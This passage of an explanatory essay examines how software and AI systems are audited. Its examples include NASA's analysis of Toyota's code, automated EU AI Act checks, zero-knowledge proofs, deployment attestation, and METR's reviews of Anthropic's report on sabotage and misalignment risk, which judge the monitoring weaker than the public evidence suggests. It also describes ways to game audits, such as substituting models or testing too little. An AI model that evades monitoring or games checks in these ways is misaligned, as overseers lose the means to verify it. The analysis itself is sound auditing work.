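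The two main static analysers gave warnings about the Camry's code with no significant overlap. One of them, Coverity, gave 418. NASA considers a count near or below one warning per thousand lines a sign of a well-managed project. The Camry's code had 1.41 per thousand lines excluding comments and blank lines, and 0.74 including them, so whether the count is above or below one depends on what counts as a line. Coverity also tends to report cautiously, which suits developers better than auditors.

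The code often broke Toyota's own rules. Toyota required every `switch` statement, which chooses between several cases, to define what happens if no case applies, but at least 105 of 343 did not. NASA points out that breaking such a rule does not automatically imply risk, though it can make code harder to understand and maintain. PVS-Studio reports that NASA's tools could check 35 MISRA rules and that the code broke 14 of them.

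NASA found no fault that explained the acceleration. Ray LaHood, then the US Transportation Secretary, announced, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." He treated NASA's failure to find such a fault as proof that there was none anywhere in the system. Koopman (2014), an engineer who testified against Toyota in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, cites trial evidence that NASA had limited time and information, and stresses that NASA did not exonerate the system. He adds that NASA analysed the main processor's software but not that of a separate chip that monitors it. NASA also took the car's memory to have error correction, apparently because Toyota had said so.

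Inferring bugs from failed checks also needs care. In the lawsuit against Toyota, the plaintiffs' side argued that measures of the code's quality predicted further bugs. Some measures may, but Boogerd and Moonen's results give little support for using a count of MISRA violations to predict them. The jury's 2013 verdict against Toyota rested on much more than a count of broken rules, including expert testimony about how the software handled failures.

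### Turning the EU AI Act into checks

The EU AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide who gets credit. These duties cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and security. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turns them into 43 pass-or-fail checks that run before release, at release and during operation.

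The law requires "appropriate levels" of robustness without giving a number, so Paul and Nandy calculate the share of attacks that a system must withstand as:

τ = max(floor, baseline − δ)

The baseline is the robustness the provider claims in its documentation, δ is the largest drop the provider will accept, and the floor is a minimum taken from a published benchmark or standard. If a provider claims 95 per cent, accepts a drop of 3 points and uses a floor of 90 per cent, its system must withstand 92 per cent of attacks. If it claims only 88 per cent, the floor applies and the system must withstand 90 per cent. Providers can make the test easier by claiming less, but only down to the floor. The program stores these numbers with the reasons for them, so an auditor can dispute them.

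The researchers tried the checks on a chatbot that gives regulated advice and on a system that writes marketing texts. Experts had audited both by hand, finding eight problems in the chatbot and four in the marketing system. The checks found all twelve. For the chatbot, they reduced the work from 72 hours to 18, including 14 hours people spent reviewing failed checks. This is encouraging, but if the researchers knew the experts' findings when they wrote the checks, finding all twelve would mean much less. The results also don't show how many false alarms the checks raised.

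One useful check compares a digital fingerprint of the chatbot's document collection with the one taken when the system was last assessed. The company had rebuilt the collection three times in six weeks without reassessing the system, and the share of test questions with invented answers rose from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent. The check detects every such change, but it also detects changes as small as a corrected comma, so somebody has to find out whether a change did any harm.

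In another check, on human oversight, staff reviewed 50 of 12,000 daily answers, which was rated far too few to detect a quality deviation of 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That target can mean different things. If 5 per cent of answers are bad, a reviewer needs 59 random answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad answer, so 50 is nearly enough. Estimating the share of bad answers to within 5 percentage points can take 385. An auditor who sees only "pass" or "fail" can't tell which meaning the programmer chose.

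The check for bias has a more serious weakness, because a company under pressure to pass could improve its chances by testing less. The check sends the same request with different implied ages, incomes, regions or genders, and compares eight features of the answers, such as how strongly they recommend something. The system passes if no feature shows a statistically significant difference. The chatbot failed on three features with 500 requests, but the same bias might not have reached significance with 20. A rule that also fixed the number of requests would help.

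The marketing system's filter shows that passing a check does not establish safety. It blocked 99.2 per cent of plainly harmful texts but let through 34 per cent of 150 claims written to be technically true yet misleading. Paul and Nandy themselves warn against misplaced confidence, because a pass covers only the encoded criteria.

### A machine-readable record

An outsider also needs the results in a form that other tools can read. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) adapts OSCAL, a format US cloud providers already use to report their security checks to the government, by adding 16 fields for AI. Some specify what a program should measure and what result it should require, while others record why a threshold is acceptable or which company policy it serves. The first author founded the company that makes the software.

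The researchers tested the software on a medical imaging system and on a credit model trained with a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. The credit model failed one of its five requirements, the one on age. The software recorded the failure and opened a task to fix it, and could also have stopped the training.

The requirements the model passed are less reassuring than they look. Its accuracy was 0.795, against a threshold of 0.70, but about 70 per cent of the applicants are good credit risks, so a program that approved everybody would score about 0.70. That program would also get a perfect result on the gender requirement, because it would treat women and men identically.

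The result of the gender check on the data before training depends on which outcome is compared. The check follows the four-fifths rule, an American guideline under which the less favoured group's rate of a favourable outcome should be at least 0.8 of the other group's. The software reported a ratio of 0.818, which passes. But the paper also gives rates of 35.16 per cent for women and 27.68 per cent for men, which are the shares that the dataset labels as bad credit risks. Their ratio is 0.787, which fails. Comparing the shares of good risks gives 64.84/72.32, or 0.90, which passes. An auditor who is told only that the check passed doesn't know which outcome the program compared or whether it was the right one.

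Experts can disagree about which comparison is right even when they have all the data. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, describe the dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The program's developer replied that it was fair by another definition, under which a given score means the same risk in each group. An auditing tool later confirmed both claims.

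The table sorts examples from the two compliance proposals by what a program can establish:

| Proposal | The program measures or compares | The program confirms only that a record exists |
|---|---|---|
| Paul and Nandy | Changes to the document collection, success of attacks, share of answers reviewed, differences between groups, machine-readable marks on generated text | The model supplier's summary of its training data, the source of each fine-tuning example, the reason for a threshold, the transparency record |
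| Cilla Ugarte and colleagues | Accuracy, differences between groups, fingerprints of data and weights, installed software | The justification for a threshold, the criteria for accepting remaining risk, the consultation behind them, links to policies and planned treatments |

The right-hand column is still useful. A missing summary is a real failure, and the chatbot's developers had no source for a third of their 42,000 fine-tuning examples. But a poor justification would pass an automated check as easily as a good one, so a person has to read the justifications.

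### Proving a result without showing the model

Companies often refuse to give outsiders their weights or data. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) applies such proofs to AI audits. In its example, a bank proves to an auditor that a credit score came from its approved model while keeping the weights secret.

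The software first converts the model's calculation into a long series of additions and multiplications, C. If x is the public input, y the output and w the secret information, the bank proves that it knows some w for which

C(x, w) = y

This alone would prove little, since the bank could choose weights that produce any score it likes. The statement also includes a digital fingerprint of the approved model, so the proof fails if the bank uses different weights. A similar fingerprint covers the set of approved inputs.

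A company could in principle prove the result of a lint rule in the same way, with the rule as the calculation and the code as the secret. The auditor would know that the hidden code passed, but not whether the rule was sensible for that code. In the hospital example, such a proof could make the claim about patterns almost certain, which would raise the overall probability from 55 to 56 per cent.

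Proofs are also slow to produce. For a model with 110 parameters, one took about 0.6 seconds, over 100,000 times as long as running the model. The largest model that Scaramuzza and colleagues tested was an image classifier with 3.5 million parameters, for which a proof took about 8 seconds. Apertus's smaller model has more than 2,000 times as many parameters. The proof also covers a version of the model with rounded numbers, so the auditor has to check that rounding doesn't affect the decision in question.

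A company can reduce the cost by proving only a random sample of its answers. If it proves one in a thousand and can't predict which ones will be chosen, an auditor has a 95 per cent chance of catching a substituted model after about 3,000 substituted answers. This may be adequate for a busy service, but not for an applicant who wants to know whether the approved model made one particular decision.

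### The code shown and the code run

A company could submit one model for audit and give its customers another. Every check on the submitted files would still pass, and so would a zero-knowledge proof about them. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the *deployment integrity gap*. Several methods narrow it:

| Method | What an outsider can learn | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint (hash) of the audited files | Whether another copy is identical | Which copy the company runs |
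| Signed, public log of loaded files | Which files the company recorded loading, and when | Whether the logging software recorded every file |
| Hash chain of inputs and outputs | Whether anybody has altered the recorded answers | Whether the audited model produced them |
| Remote attestation | What software a protected processor loaded | Whether the hardware is secure and handles every customer's requests |

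A hash chain links each record to the one before it. If xᵢ is the i-th input, yᵢ the answer, m the fingerprint of the audited model and H a function that computes fingerprints, then:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ, yᵢ, m)

If somebody changes an old answer, every later value in the chain changes. But the company could recalculate the whole chain undetected unless it regularly sends the latest value to an outsider. It could also record the audited model's fingerprint beside answers from another model, so the auditor needs to rerun some of the inputs or request proofs for them.

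Remote attestation is the most direct of these methods. A protected part of the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with a key built into the hardware. A customer can compare this fingerprint with the one in the audit report before sending any data. The customer has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and Scaramuzza and colleagues note that a flaw in the processor could break the guarantee. The company could also send some requests to an ordinary server, so each customer's connection has to end inside the protected part.

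The fingerprint must cover everything that affects the answers. In Paul and Nandy's chatbot, the weights stayed the same while changes to the document collection made the answers worse. Attestation of the weights alone would not have detected those changes. Even complete attestation only shows that the system in use is the one that was audited, including any faults the audit missed.

### What the laws ask for

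The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to demonstrate compliance. Providers that break these duties can be fined €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Both compliance papers give the original Act's start date for the duties, August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as credit scoring, to December 2027 at the latest. A provider should therefore take its deadline from the amended regulation, not from either paper.

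When Cilla Ugarte and colleagues wrote, the first European standard for meeting these duties was still a draft. Once the EU officially recognises such a standard, a provider that follows it can claim a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities start by assuming it complies. A pass would then have a greater legal effect, although the evidence behind it would be the same.

American state laws have concentrated on the developers of the most capable models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises three of these laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72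 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the audit requirement as a first for a state law.

A program could easily check compliance with parts of these laws, such as whether a framework is on a company's website or whether a report is dated within 72 hours of the recorded time of an incident. A person with access to the company would have to judge whether the framework would prevent a disaster and whether staff recognised an incident when it happened.

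Aviation offers a model for such audits. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes three conditions for audits in aviation: the auditor is independent, follows a traceable process under a standard, and tests each requirement at the level it concerns. For example, a requirement for the whole aircraft needs a test of the whole aircraft. AI evaluations often don't meet this last condition. The paper cites a review in which over 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI examined the model, and only 3 per cent examined the full system. By the same principle, a claim about a hospital's chatbot needs evidence gathered while the chatbot is connected to the hospital's records.

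### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Some reviewers already assess a company's whole argument for safety instead of checking a list of requirements. In March, the non-profit METR (2026), which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted text and other material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes Anthropic's argument and the redactions for the public version, then assesses whether the information is adequate and the reasoning rigorous. METR found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would improve some parts. It also committed to publishing a new review if the final public version differed in ways that affected its opinion.

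In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's later claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

A checklist might cover whether the report states a level of risk, gives evidence for it and describes how the company monitors its models. The report could pass every item, and the checklist still wouldn't reveal METR's main finding, that the conclusion is probably true for a reason other than the safeguards. If the risk is low because capabilities are limited, the company needs a new argument for a more capable model, even if it keeps every safeguard and passes the same checklist again.

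METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A check for whether monitoring exists would have passed with or without those examples.

METR's method lacks much of what makes a linter useful. It requires experts and confidential material, and the company decides how much to show. METR was also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Another group with the same documents might reach a different best guess, and rerunning a program would not show which group was right.
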